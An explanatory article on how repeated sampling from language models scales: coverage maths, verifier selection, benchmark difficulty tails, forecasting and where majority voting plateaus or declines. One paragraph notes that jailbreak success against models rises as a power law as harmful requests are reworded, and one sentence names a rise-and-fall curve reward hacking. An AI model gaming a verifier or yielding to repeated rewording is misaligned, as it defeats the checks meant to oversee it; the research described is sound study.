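# Where repeated sampling from AI models stops paying off, and what gets past the limit

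## What does it mean to buy better answers with more samples?

Repeated sampling is a way to get better answers from an AI model without changing the model. The user asks the same question many times and keeps one of the answers. A language model writes its output piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same question seldom produces the same text twice. In a set of attempts at a mathematics problem, only some will contain a mistake. Anyone who can tell which attempts are correct can turn a model that is occasionally right into a system that is right most of the time, using more computing time instead of more training.

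Researchers call the wider practice test-time scaling or inference scaling. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as varying only a budget while the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. That budget could be, for example, the number of samples, the depth of a search or the number of rounds of checking.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic set-up. A model, called the generator, independently produces N attempts at a problem, called candidates, and a verifier judges them to select the one the system submits. For computer code, the verifier may be a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and check the outputs. For formal mathematics, it may be a proof checker, which checks every step. Where no such tool exists, it may be a reward model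 (a network trained to predict how good an answer is) or another language model prompted to judge the candidates. These verifiers differ enormously in reliability.

There are two ways to count success, and they can give very different numbers. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, imagines a question-answering service that generates 100 answers to each question. Coverage, also written pass@N, counts a question as solved if any of the 100 answers is correct. But the user receives only one answer, and benefits from a correct answer among the 100 only if the system can find it.

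### How the system picks one

Majority vote selects the answer that occurs most often among the candidates. It needs no verifier, only a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that it fails on problems where most attempts converge on the same wrong answer.

Rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time and stops at the first one the verifier accepts. The number of draws varies, though in practice it is capped. If three attempts in ten are correct and the verifier makes no mistakes, the search ends after a little over three draws on average. If the verifier accepts no candidate before the cap, the system returns nothing. Emadi calls this abstention, and in some applications it is much better than a wrong answer.

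Best-of-N draws a fixed number of candidate answers, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. It can pick out a correct answer that occurs only once, which a vote would miss. It always returns an answer, even if the best candidate is poor.

Tree search scores attempts before they are complete. The generator writes several versions of an opening step, the verifier scores them, and the search extends the promising ones and drops the rest or explores them less, until a branch reaches an answer. Beam search, a simple version, keeps a fixed number of partial attempts at each step. *LATTS* (2025) also describes a lookahead variant, which continues each partial attempt a few steps further before scoring it. These methods need a verifier that can judge partial attempts, and Niu and colleagues warn that a noisy one will prune branches that would have led to the answer.

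The rules can be combined. For programming problems, one procedure in *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) discards the candidates that fail the verifier, then takes a vote among the rest. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) uses "parallel scaling" for methods that generate complete, separate attempts, and "hybrid" for tree and beam search, which combine parallel branches with step-by-step work.

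### The chance that a correct candidate exists

Take a single problem, and let p be the probability that one attempt at it is correct. The attempt is then wrong with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, two in a row are both wrong with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one is correct, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

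The formula gives these results for a problem the generator solves 30% of the time and one it solves 1% of the time.

| Candidates (N) | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Coverage, p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 2 | 51% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 9.6% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Each new candidate raises the chance of having a correct answer by less than the one before. Zhao and Ren (2026) write this gain as p(1 − p)^k in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, where p is the chance that a single candidate is correct and k is the number already drawn, because a new candidate helps only if all the earlier ones were wrong. With p = 0.3, the second candidate adds 21 percentage points, the third 14.7 and the tenth 1.2. With p = 0.01, the gain shrinks so slowly that the hundredth candidate still adds over a third as much as the first.

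The formula also gives the number of candidates needed to reach a target coverage. Reaching 99% takes 13 candidates when p = 0.3 and 459 when p = 0.01. When p is small, the number is close to ln(1/δ)/p, where δ is the accepted risk of failure and ln is the natural logarithm. Halving a small p therefore roughly doubles the number of candidates, and a problem that the generator solves once in a million attempts needs about 4.6 million candidates for 99% coverage.

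This arithmetic depends on three conditions. First, p must be above zero, because otherwise no number of candidates helps. Brown and colleagues observe that a model which gives every possible text some nonzero probability would reach full coverage with unlimited samples, but sampling on that scale is impractical. Second, the attempts must be independent. They are independent when each starts afresh from the same question, but not when later attempts build on earlier ones. Third, the formula must be applied to one problem at a time. Zhao and Ren give an example in which half the problems in a set have p = 0 and the other half have p = 1. Two attempts at each problem cover exactly half of the set, but putting the average, p = 1/2, into the formula would give three quarters. Measured coverage curves average over problems of very unequal difficulty, so they can look quite unlike the curve for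 any single problem.

### The chance that the system selects it

A correct candidate in the pool is worth nothing until the system hands it in. Emadi splits the success rate on a problem into two factors:

success = coverage × selection factor,

where the selection factor is the probability that the system picks a correct candidate, given that the pool contains at least one. The split is exact. It does not even need independent attempts, since independence only enters the formula for coverage. It does assume that the system hands in one of the candidates and does not write a new answer of its own. And for a set of problems one has to multiply the factors problem by problem and then average, because the product of the two averages is generally a different number.

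With one candidate, coverage is p and the selection factor is 1, since there is nothing to choose. Coverage rises as N grows, but if the system picks a candidate at random, the selection factor falls just enough to keep the success rate at p. At p = 0.3 and N = 10, for example, coverage is 97.2% and the selection factor is 0.309, so their product is still 30%. The extra nine candidates therefore help only if the system chooses better than at random.

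Emadi works through an example of this with made-up numbers. The generator has p = 0.2 and uses one unit of a 12-unit budget per candidate. A weaker selector uses 0.1 units per candidate and has a selection factor of 0.65, while a stronger one uses 0.8 units and has a factor of 0.95.

| | Cheap selector | Better selector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates within budget | 10 | 6 |
| Coverage | 89.3% | 73.8% |
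| Success rate | 58.0% | 70.1% |

The system with the better selector outperforms the cheap one with four fewer candidates. If its selection factor stays at 0.65, the cheap system cannot exceed 65%, however many candidates it generates. The constant factor is a simplification. It cannot hold at N = 1, and in a real system the factor may rise or fall as the pool grows.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a useful measure for deciding what to improve next. It is the share of the gap between the success rate of a single attempt and coverage (the success rate with perfect selection) that a system recovers. In Emadi's example, the weaker selector recovers about 55% of the gap and the better one about 93%. A low share suggests that the selector is the bottleneck. When the share is high, a better selector can add little, because it can't choose a correct answer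 that the generator never produced.

### Three shapes of curve, and what they cost

For systems that gain from sampling at all, the curve of success rate against number of candidates usually takes one of three shapes.

The success curve may keep rising with more samples, but by smaller and smaller steps. This happens when the verifier is perfect, because the selection factor stays at 1 and success equals coverage. For a single problem with p above zero, the curve then approaches 100%.

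Accuracy may level off at a ceiling below 100% as samples are added. This happens when the selection factor settles at 0.65, for example, or when the verifier accepts some wrong candidates. It also happens over a set of problems if the generator never solves some of them, and then even a perfect verifier can't raise the ceiling.

Success may also rise and then fall as candidates are added. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so once it is close to that limit, a continuing decline in the selection factor lowers success. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.3 and that the selection factor is 0.9 with five candidates and 0.6 with fifty. Success then falls from 75% with five candidates to 60% with fifty. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) includes both steady improvement and this rise and fall in its classification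 of best-of-N curves, and calls the latter reward hacking.

The shapes are hard to tell apart at small N. A curve that has begun to flatten may be slowly approaching 100%, may have reached a ceiling below 100%, or may be near a peak, after which it will fall.

Repeated sampling can become unaffordable even if the success rate never stops rising. Cost grows roughly in proportion to N, since the system has to generate and check every candidate. Suppose one candidate gives a 20% success rate and each doubling of N adds 5 points. Two candidates give 25%, four give 30%, and reaching 80% takes 4,096. The last 5 points require 2,048 of those candidates, which account for half the money spent. So when each doubling adds a constant gain, cost grows exponentially with the success rate.

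Charts tend to hide how fast the cost rises. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that such results are usually plotted with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, so exponentially rising cost looks like steady progress along a straight line. The line must eventually flatten because the score can't exceed 100%, so the full curve is a stretched S. The single-problem formula already has this shape. With p = 0.01, going from 40 candidates to 80 adds 22 percentage points, 80 to 160 adds 25, and 160 to 320 adds 16.

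Ord also distinguishes shifting the whole curve on such a chart to the left from making it steeper or raising its plateau. A shift to the left means reaching the same scores at a cost lower by some constant factor, which Ord considers useful but not great progress when costs are exponential. A steeper slope or a higher plateau counts for more. In the terms used above, doubling a small p shifts the curve to the left, because it halves the number of candidates needed for a given coverage. Raising the level at which the selection factor settles raises the plateau.

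### Random error and systematic error

Verifiers make mistakes, and the remedy depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose someone repeatedly measures a line exactly 100 mm long, using a ruler whose first 2 mm have broken off. The missing piece adds 2 mm to every reading. Their slightly unsteady hand also shifts each reading up or down by about 1 mm, and this error differs each time. One reading might be 101.3 mm and the next 102.8 mm.

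Averaging divides the typical error from the unsteady hand by the square root of the number of readings, so 100 readings reduce the 1 mm of wobble to 0.1 mm. But the average approaches 102 mm instead of the true 100 mm, however many readings it includes. The US standards agency NIST (1994) defines random error as a reading minus the mean that endless repetition would give, and systematic error as that mean minus the true value. For the reading of 101.3 mm, the random error is −0.7 mm and the systematic error is +2 mm. Below, variance means random error, which averaging removes, and bias means systematic error, which averaging leaves in place.

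A verifier's score is also a measurement of a candidate's quality. A language model that grades the same solution twice may give it a 6 and then an 8. Averaging several gradings reduces this variance. If the model favors long solutions whether or not they are right, averaging doesn't reduce the error, because it is present in every grading. Drawing more candidates, instead of grading one candidate more often, raises coverage, but it also produces more wrong answers that a biased verifier may score too highly.

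Before paying for more samples, it helps to know which of the three curves the system is on and what would move it to a better one. If correct answers are very rare, either the generator needs to improve or the budget has to be very large. If the evaluation is noisy, repeating it may be enough. If the verifier is biased, neither remedy will help much, and the money is better spent on a different way of checking answers.

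## How quickly does a correct answer turn up among the samples?

Nobody knows a problem's solve rate p in advance, so how fast coverage rises on real tasks has to be measured. A lot of later work reuses measurements by Brown and colleagues, who drew 10,000 candidates per problem on four sets: 128 grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 128 harder competition problems (MATH), 130 MATH problems restated in the proof language Lean (MiniF2F-MATH) and 140 programming-contest problems (CodeContests). They stopped at 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects, because each attempt is a long session with editing tools.

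| Generator and benchmark | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 27% | 98.4% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

With 250 attempts, a much weaker model beat the best system of the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

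On the two sets of word problems, a candidate counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, so a lucky guess counts too. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written for GSM8K, and over 90% followed valid steps, even on problems the model rarely solved, which suggests that few were lucky guesses. They didn't run this check on Pythia-160M, a tiny model, and some of its 57% coverage on MATH may well come from guessing. A majority vote over the same candidates scores far below these coverage figures.

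Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with the formula

ln(coverage) ≈ a·N^b,

where a and b are constants, both negative, that differ between models and tasks. When coverage is high, −ln(coverage) is almost equal to the miss rate, the share of problems still unsolved (at 95% coverage it is 5.1%, against a miss rate of 5%). So the formula amounts to a power law: multiplying N by a given factor always divides the miss rate by the same factor. The fit is good for most pairs of model and task and visibly poor for some, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. They also noticed that models from one family trace nearly the same S-shaped curve on a given task, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis. A stronger model in the family thus acts like a fixed multiplier on the number of candidates.

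### Why the benchmark is slower than its problems

A power law is odd here, because under the coverage formula the chance of missing any one problem is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined the records for 128 MATH problems and found that this chance does fall exponentially on each problem, and that the slower power law appears only in the average across problems.

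Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on a set of 128 MATH problems. If every problem had that rate, ten attempts at each would cover 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%, of the set. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used each problem's measured rate instead and got 61%. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems, so ten attempts can't raise it much above the 66% of the set that the other 84 make up.

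Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average solve rate into the formula overestimates coverage unless all problems are equally hard. Extra attempts at easy problems are mostly wasted and can't make up for the misses on hard ones.

Unequal difficulty explains why the curve is slower, but it produces a power law only if the number of problems falls in a particular way as the solve rate drops. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on, halving with each tenfold drop in solve rate. The average miss rate is then 65% after 10 candidates, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in N solves roughly one more group, leaving about half as many problems unsolved.

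Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. For large N, the miss rate falls as N^(−b) if the density of solve rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. In other words, the share of problems with a solve rate below some small x must shrink in proportion to x^b. The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in tests of jailbreaking, where an attacker rewords a harmful request until the model complies. Most models' resistance fell as a power law, but Llama 3 8B's fell faster. All 159 requests got through to it within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of very hard cases to slow the average down.

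It is less clear why benchmarks should have such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers deliberately spread the difficulty of their problems, and that researchers pay more attention to tidy patterns. If they are right, the exponent is specific to a model and a set of problems, and users have little reason to expect the same exponent on their own tasks. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues still use the power law for models they trained that year, and report that its slope depends on the weight given to hard problems in training.

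### What it costs to halve the misses

We can do the calculation exactly if the solve rate p follows a Beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1−p)^(β−1). A small α concentrates problems near p = 0, and a small β concentrates them near p = 1.

To average the chance of a miss, (1 − p)^N, over the benchmark, multiply it by the density and integrate. The multiplication only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result is another integral of the same type. Writing B for the Beta function, which is the value of such an integral, and Γ for the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions,

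miss rate = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

The first bracket does not depend on N, and the second approaches N^(−α) as N grows, so for large N the miss rate is close to a constant times N^(−α). When α = β = 1, all solve rates are equally common and the miss rate is exactly 1/(N + 1).

Now multiply the number of candidates by m. The miss rate changes by the factor m^(−α), which equals one half when

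m = 2^(1/α).

Each halving of the miss rate takes twice as many candidates when α = 1, four times as many when α = 0.5, and about ten times as many (2^3.33) when α = 0.3. A benchmark with α = 0.3 and a 20% miss rate after 100 candidates needs about 1,000 to reach 10%, 10,000 to reach 5% and 100,000 to reach 2.5%. On a single problem with p = 0.01, by contrast, each halving of the chance of failure takes another 69 candidates, no matter how many have already been drawn.

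An α of 0.3 is realistic. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Bay and Yearick report a mean solve rate of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.48 between the outcomes of two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem. In the Beta model, the mean is α/(α + β) and the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), so these values give α ≈ 0.29 and β ≈ 0.79. The table compares that model with measured coverage. The measured figure for 1,000 candidates comes from *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026), which uses Brown and colleagues' data.

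| Candidates (N) | Measured coverage | If all problems were equally hard | Beta model, α ≈ 0.29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 61% | 96% | 59% |
| 100 | 82.9% | over 99.99% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 93.3% | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | over 99.99% | 94% |

The Beta model is far more accurate than the equal-difficulty formula, but it overestimates the miss rate at large N. It predicts that about 5.5% of the problems remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but only two of the 128 (1.6%) did. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the measured miss rate fell by a factor of 2.5, slightly more than the halving that α = 0.3 implies.

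### Problems that no budget solves

If a model has no chance of solving a share π₀ of the benchmark's problems (p = 0), coverage levels off at 1 − π₀, as Bay and Yearick show. On CodeContests this share may be large. Singh and Singh count 87 of the 140 problems on which Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts. The Pythia models solved none, and Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

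A run of failures does not prove that p is zero. A problem with a solve rate of one in 10,000 would still fail 10,000 times in a row 37% of the time. Assuming p = 0 for the 87 problems also raises the estimated miss rate after 1,000 candidates to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% under a standard statistical correction that gives each of them a solve rate of about one in 20,000.

Sometimes a correct answer is graded as wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct matched the answer key on all but one of the GSM8K problems within 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues found that the key for that problem was wrong. They also ran the CodeContests tests on solutions known to be correct. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, the tests rejected at least one such solution, often because the problem allows several outputs and the tests accept only one. Grading errors could therefore explain a few of the apparent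 ceilings on coverage.

### Why a second model often fails on the same problems

An obvious remedy is to draw some of the samples from a different model. Suppose two models each leave 20% of the problems unsolved. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only 4% of the problems, but if they failed on exactly the same problems, adding the second model would still leave 20% unsolved.

Real pairs of models are closer to the second case. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across the 128 MATH problems. On 38 of those problems, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models would have added 5 percentage points of coverage if their failures were independent, but it added only 1.6. Across the pairs of models Iyengar tested on MATH and CodeContests, assuming independence overstated the gain by 2.8 points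 on average and by about 7 at worst.

The second model's value depends on how well it does on the problems the first one still fails after its share of the budget. A weak model with unusual strengths can therefore be more useful than a strong model with the same gaps as the first. Variety alone has limits, though. All 175 systems with published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues checked by human reviewers, failed the same 26 issues. Including those 26, 67 issues were each solved by fewer than 5% of the systems.

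### Can a few attempts predict the rest of the curve?

Drawing 10,000 candidates per problem takes a lot of compute, so evaluators would like to draw 16 or 64 and extrapolate. Singh and Singh worked out how much evaluators can conclude from such samples without assuming anything about how difficulty is distributed.

In Zhao and Ren's example, half the problems have p = 0 and half have p = 1. One attempt per problem cannot distinguish this set from one where every problem has p = 0.5, although the two sets differ in coverage with two candidates. A second attempt at each problem would distinguish them, but attempting a million more problems once each would not. With m attempts per problem, the data give the benchmark averages of p, p² and so on up to p^m. Coverage with N candidates depends on the averages up to p^N, so the data determine it up to N = m. For larger N, they usually limit coverage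 to a range, and adding problems doesn't reduce that range to a single value.

Singh and Singh computed these ranges for coverage with 1,000 candidates, using Brown and colleagues' data to see what a smaller experiment would have left uncertain.

| Benchmark and generator | Range from 16 attempts per problem | Range from 64 | Estimate from all 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% | 93.3% |
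| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 92.5% to over 99.99% | 96.8% to 96.9% | 96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

With 16 attempts, the highest miss rate in the range is about 1.5 times the lowest for CodeContests and over 2,600 times the lowest for MATH with the 70B model. Going from 16 attempts to 64 narrows the ranges greatly in these four cases. But the calculation assumes that the evaluator knows exactly how common each number of successes is, which would require unlimited problems. Having only 128 problems adds ordinary sampling error.

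A forecaster can narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) make the best case for this in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They first explain why the common method, fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes, predicts poorly. The fitted points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also reflect a term that fades later. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

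Their alternative fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. It also gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because at large N nearly all the uncertainty is about the hardest problems. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of the other methods they compared when tested against 10,000 samples per problem on MATH, CodeContests and a jailbreaking benchmark. They acknowledge that they could not measure solve rates below one in 10,000, and that a real benchmark may not follow a Beta distribution.

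A smooth Beta curve can't represent a single very hard problem, such as the one Llama-3-70B-Instruct faces on GSM8K. The model solves that problem 13 times in 10,000 and every other problem more than 20% of the time. Singh and Singh fitted a Beta curve to what 64 attempts per problem would show, and it predicted a miss rate of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts, when the real figure was about 0.2%. On MATH, the same method overestimated the 8B model's miss rate by a third. The Beta model also did slightly worse than a power law in Iyengar's comparison. In forecasts from 32 attempts per problem out to 8,192, its coverage estimates were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the power law. Iyengar's power law was Brown and colleagues' formula, which can't exceed 100% when a is negative. This may be part of why it did better than the straight lines that Kazdan and colleagues tested.

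These results are compatible, because Singh and Singh do not reject parametric forecasts. They ask evaluators to report them separately from direct measurements, along with the range that the data alone allow. A forecast that has worked on similar problems at large N deserves some trust, but a good fit to the first 16 attempts is weak evidence about the thousandth attempt.

Where a reliable automatic check exists, an evaluator can also avoid most of the extrapolation. To estimate coverage at 1,000 candidates, they can sample each problem until the first success and stop after 1,000 failures. The share of problems solved is a direct estimate of that coverage. Based on the measured curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, this would take roughly 110 attempts per problem on average instead of 1,000, and most of them would go to the problems that determine the estimate.

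## Why does majority voting stop improving?

Most questions have no automatic check that can pick out a correct answer from the candidates, so majority voting is the usual substitute. Its accuracy levels off much sooner than coverage does, often within a few dozen candidates.

### A vote converges to the most common answer

For a given problem, the generator produces each possible answer with a fixed probability. As the number of candidates grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most probable answer eventually wins. The vote's accuracy on the problem therefore tends to 100% if that answer is correct and to 0% if it is wrong. Even when it is wrong, coverage tends to 100% as long as the correct answer has a nonzero probability.

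Bay and Yearick show that the vote's accuracy over a whole benchmark converges to the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) contains an earlier theorem to the same effect, in which the limit depends only on the model's distribution of answers. Sampling more candidates brings the vote closer to this limit but can't change it.

Suppose that 30% of attempts at a problem give the correct answer, 35% give the same wrong answer, and the remaining 35% all give different wrong answers.

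| Candidates (N) | Coverage | Accuracy of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 42% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 27% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 2.5% |

Voting helps at first because the scattered answers get one vote each and soon fall behind. The two remaining answers then compete, and the correct one gets about 30 of every 65 votes between them. It often leads by luck in a small sample, but rarely in a large one. If the correct answer came up in 35% of attempts and its rival in 30%, the vote's accuracy would climb toward 100% with more samples, even though the model would still be wrong in 65% of its attempts.

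The number of candidates this takes depends on the gap between the top two answers. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of candidates, N, but random fluctuations grow only in proportion to the square root of N, so the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. In the example, where the gap is 5 percentage points, the more common answer needs about 700 candidates to have a 95% probability of being ahead. If the top two answers had probabilities of 50% and 15%, about a dozen candidates would be enough.

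### How large the gap is in practice

Brown and colleagues sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct 10,000 times on each of 128 MATH problems. Iyengar calculates that majority-vote accuracy stays near 43%, or about 55 problems, while coverage reaches 98%, meaning that at least one sample is correct for 126 problems.

| Generator and benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
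| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 27% | 43% | 98% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% (10,000) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% (256) |

Voting improves on a single attempt in all three rows, but nearly all of the improvement on MATH comes early. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting an answer from their samples: a plain vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the method that gained the most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. Coverage rose by over 15 points in the same range, mostly on problems where a correct answer appears less than once in a hundred attempts, which is too rare to win a vote.

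The last row of the table comes from Bay and Yearick, who analyzed 256 candidate answers to each of 500 MATH problems. Majority voting had stopped improving by about 64 candidates. They attribute this to the small number of answers that the model is likely to give. They measure that number as 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each answer to a problem. Ten equally likely answers give a value of 10, and rare answers add little. The median problem had a value of about 13, and they suggest that the number of candidates a vote needs is of roughly that order.

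That rule of thumb works better for a benchmark than for a single problem. The worked example above has a value of only 4.7, but its vote still takes hundreds of candidates to settle because the leading answers are nearly tied. A benchmark average can look flat long before that. Only a minority of problems have such close votes, and as candidates are added, some of these move toward the right answer and others away from it, so the changes partly offset each other.

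An answer can win the vote by being the most common, even without an outright majority, and the same data show why this matters. The model gave the correct answer in more than half of its attempts on just 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%. On the other 25% that the vote got right, the correct answer won with less than half the votes because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

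Stronger models have a higher limit. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B would score 90.0% on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, with majority voting over unlimited candidates. The model's accuracy was still rising between 10 and 100 candidates on all four benchmarks plotted in the paper, so voting does not always stop improving after a few dozen candidates.

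### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Extra votes past the limit waste money, and sometimes they also make the answers worse. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions up to 1,000 times each. The vote's accuracy rose and then fell on both a set of high-school physics questions and a set of 500 claims to fact-check.

They explain the reversal by splitting the questions into easy ones, where the most common answer is correct, and hard ones, where it is wrong. On one of the fact-checking claims, GPT-3.5 was right 67% of the time, so more votes helped. On another, it gave the right answer 34% of the time and one wrong answer 56% of the time, so more votes hurt. The overall curve is the sum of these two effects, which change at different rates as votes are added.

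With only two possible answers, the speeds can be calculated exactly. Let q be the probability that one attempt is correct. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy on that question by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) × (2q − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two extra votes matter only if a single vote separates the answers and both new votes go to the one behind. The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below. The other factors determine how long the changes last: once n is large, each change is about 4q(1 − q) times the one before. For q = 0.85 that is 0.51, so the gains are soon over. For q = 0.4 it is 0.96, and the losses go on for a long time.

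The next table assumes that 60% of the questions are easy and uses these two values of q, which Chen and colleagues also use in a simulation.

| Votes | Easy questions (q = 0.85) | Hard questions (q = 0.4) | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71.1% |
| 9 | 99% | 27% | 70.3% |
| 21 | over 99.9% | 17% | 67.0% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 60.8% |

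Five votes are best here, 21 are no better than one, and the limit is 60%. Chen and colleagues derive the best number by finding where the gain on easy questions equals the loss on hard ones. If a share α of the questions is easy, with solve rate p₁, and the rest have solve rate p₂, then for mixtures whose accuracy rises and then falls it is approximately

N* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

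For this mixture the formula gives 5.2.

Single-attempt accuracy is a very poor predictor of how accuracy will change with more votes. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, plots voting accuracy for five sets of two-answer questions, all with 75% accuracy on one attempt. As votes are added, accuracy stays flat, falls, rises slowly, rises and then falls, or dips and then recovers. Simple examples show how sets can differ. If the model has a 75% chance of getting each question right on any attempt, voting accuracy approaches 100%. If it always gets three quarters of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong, voting changes nothing. If it always gets 60% of the questions right and has a 37.5% chance on each attempt at the others, voting accuracy falls toward 60%.

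Late changes in the accuracy curve come mostly from questions with q close to one half, because votes on those questions take the most samples to settle. A pilot with few attempts per question therefore predicts the accuracy of a large vote poorly. Liu proves that J graded attempts per question are enough to determine the accuracy of votes with up to J candidates, but in general not of larger votes, even with unlimited questions. Singh and Singh found the same obstacle for coverage.

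It is less clear how common such declines are in practice. Chen and colleagues' evidence comes from one older model and from questions with only a handful of possible answers, so wrong votes are split among few options. Komiyama and colleagues regard declines as exceptions and report that voting generally improves with N across datasets. It is safer to expect a plateau, and a fall is most likely where many questions have a wrong answer only slightly ahead of the right one.

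### Changing the distribution of answers

The limit depends on the distribution of answers, so raising it requires changing that distribution or the weight of each vote. One option is to mix two models. Suppose model A gives the correct answer 40% of the time and wrong answer X 45% of the time, while model B gives the correct answer 35% of the time and a different wrong answer, Y, 40% of the time. With enough samples from either model alone, its most common wrong answer wins the vote. An equal mixture gives the correct answer 37.5% of the time, X 22.5% and Y 20%, so the correct answer wins. This works only because the models make different mistakes. If X and Y were the same answer, that answer would get 42.5% of the votes and win.

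In Komiyama and colleagues' experiments, adding Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 to GPT-OSS-20B raised the limit on AIME 2025 from 90.0% to 93.3%. Nemotron's own limit is 73.0%. The competition has 30 problems a year, so the gain is one problem.

Another option is to weight the votes by a reward model's scores. In the example with 30% and 35%, the correct answer wins with enough samples if its candidates get, on average, at least 1.17 times the weight of candidates with the leading wrong answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* argues that a reward model which scores correct solutions higher on average raises the limit, and weighted votes consistently did better in its experiments. A weighted vote still has a limit, which also depends on the reward model.

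A third idea is to make the model favor attempts that are already likely. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete attempt to some power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a power of 4, an attempt that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This requires no verifier or training, and it often makes a single attempt more accurate. However, *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that it can also make the correct answer lose the majority vote.

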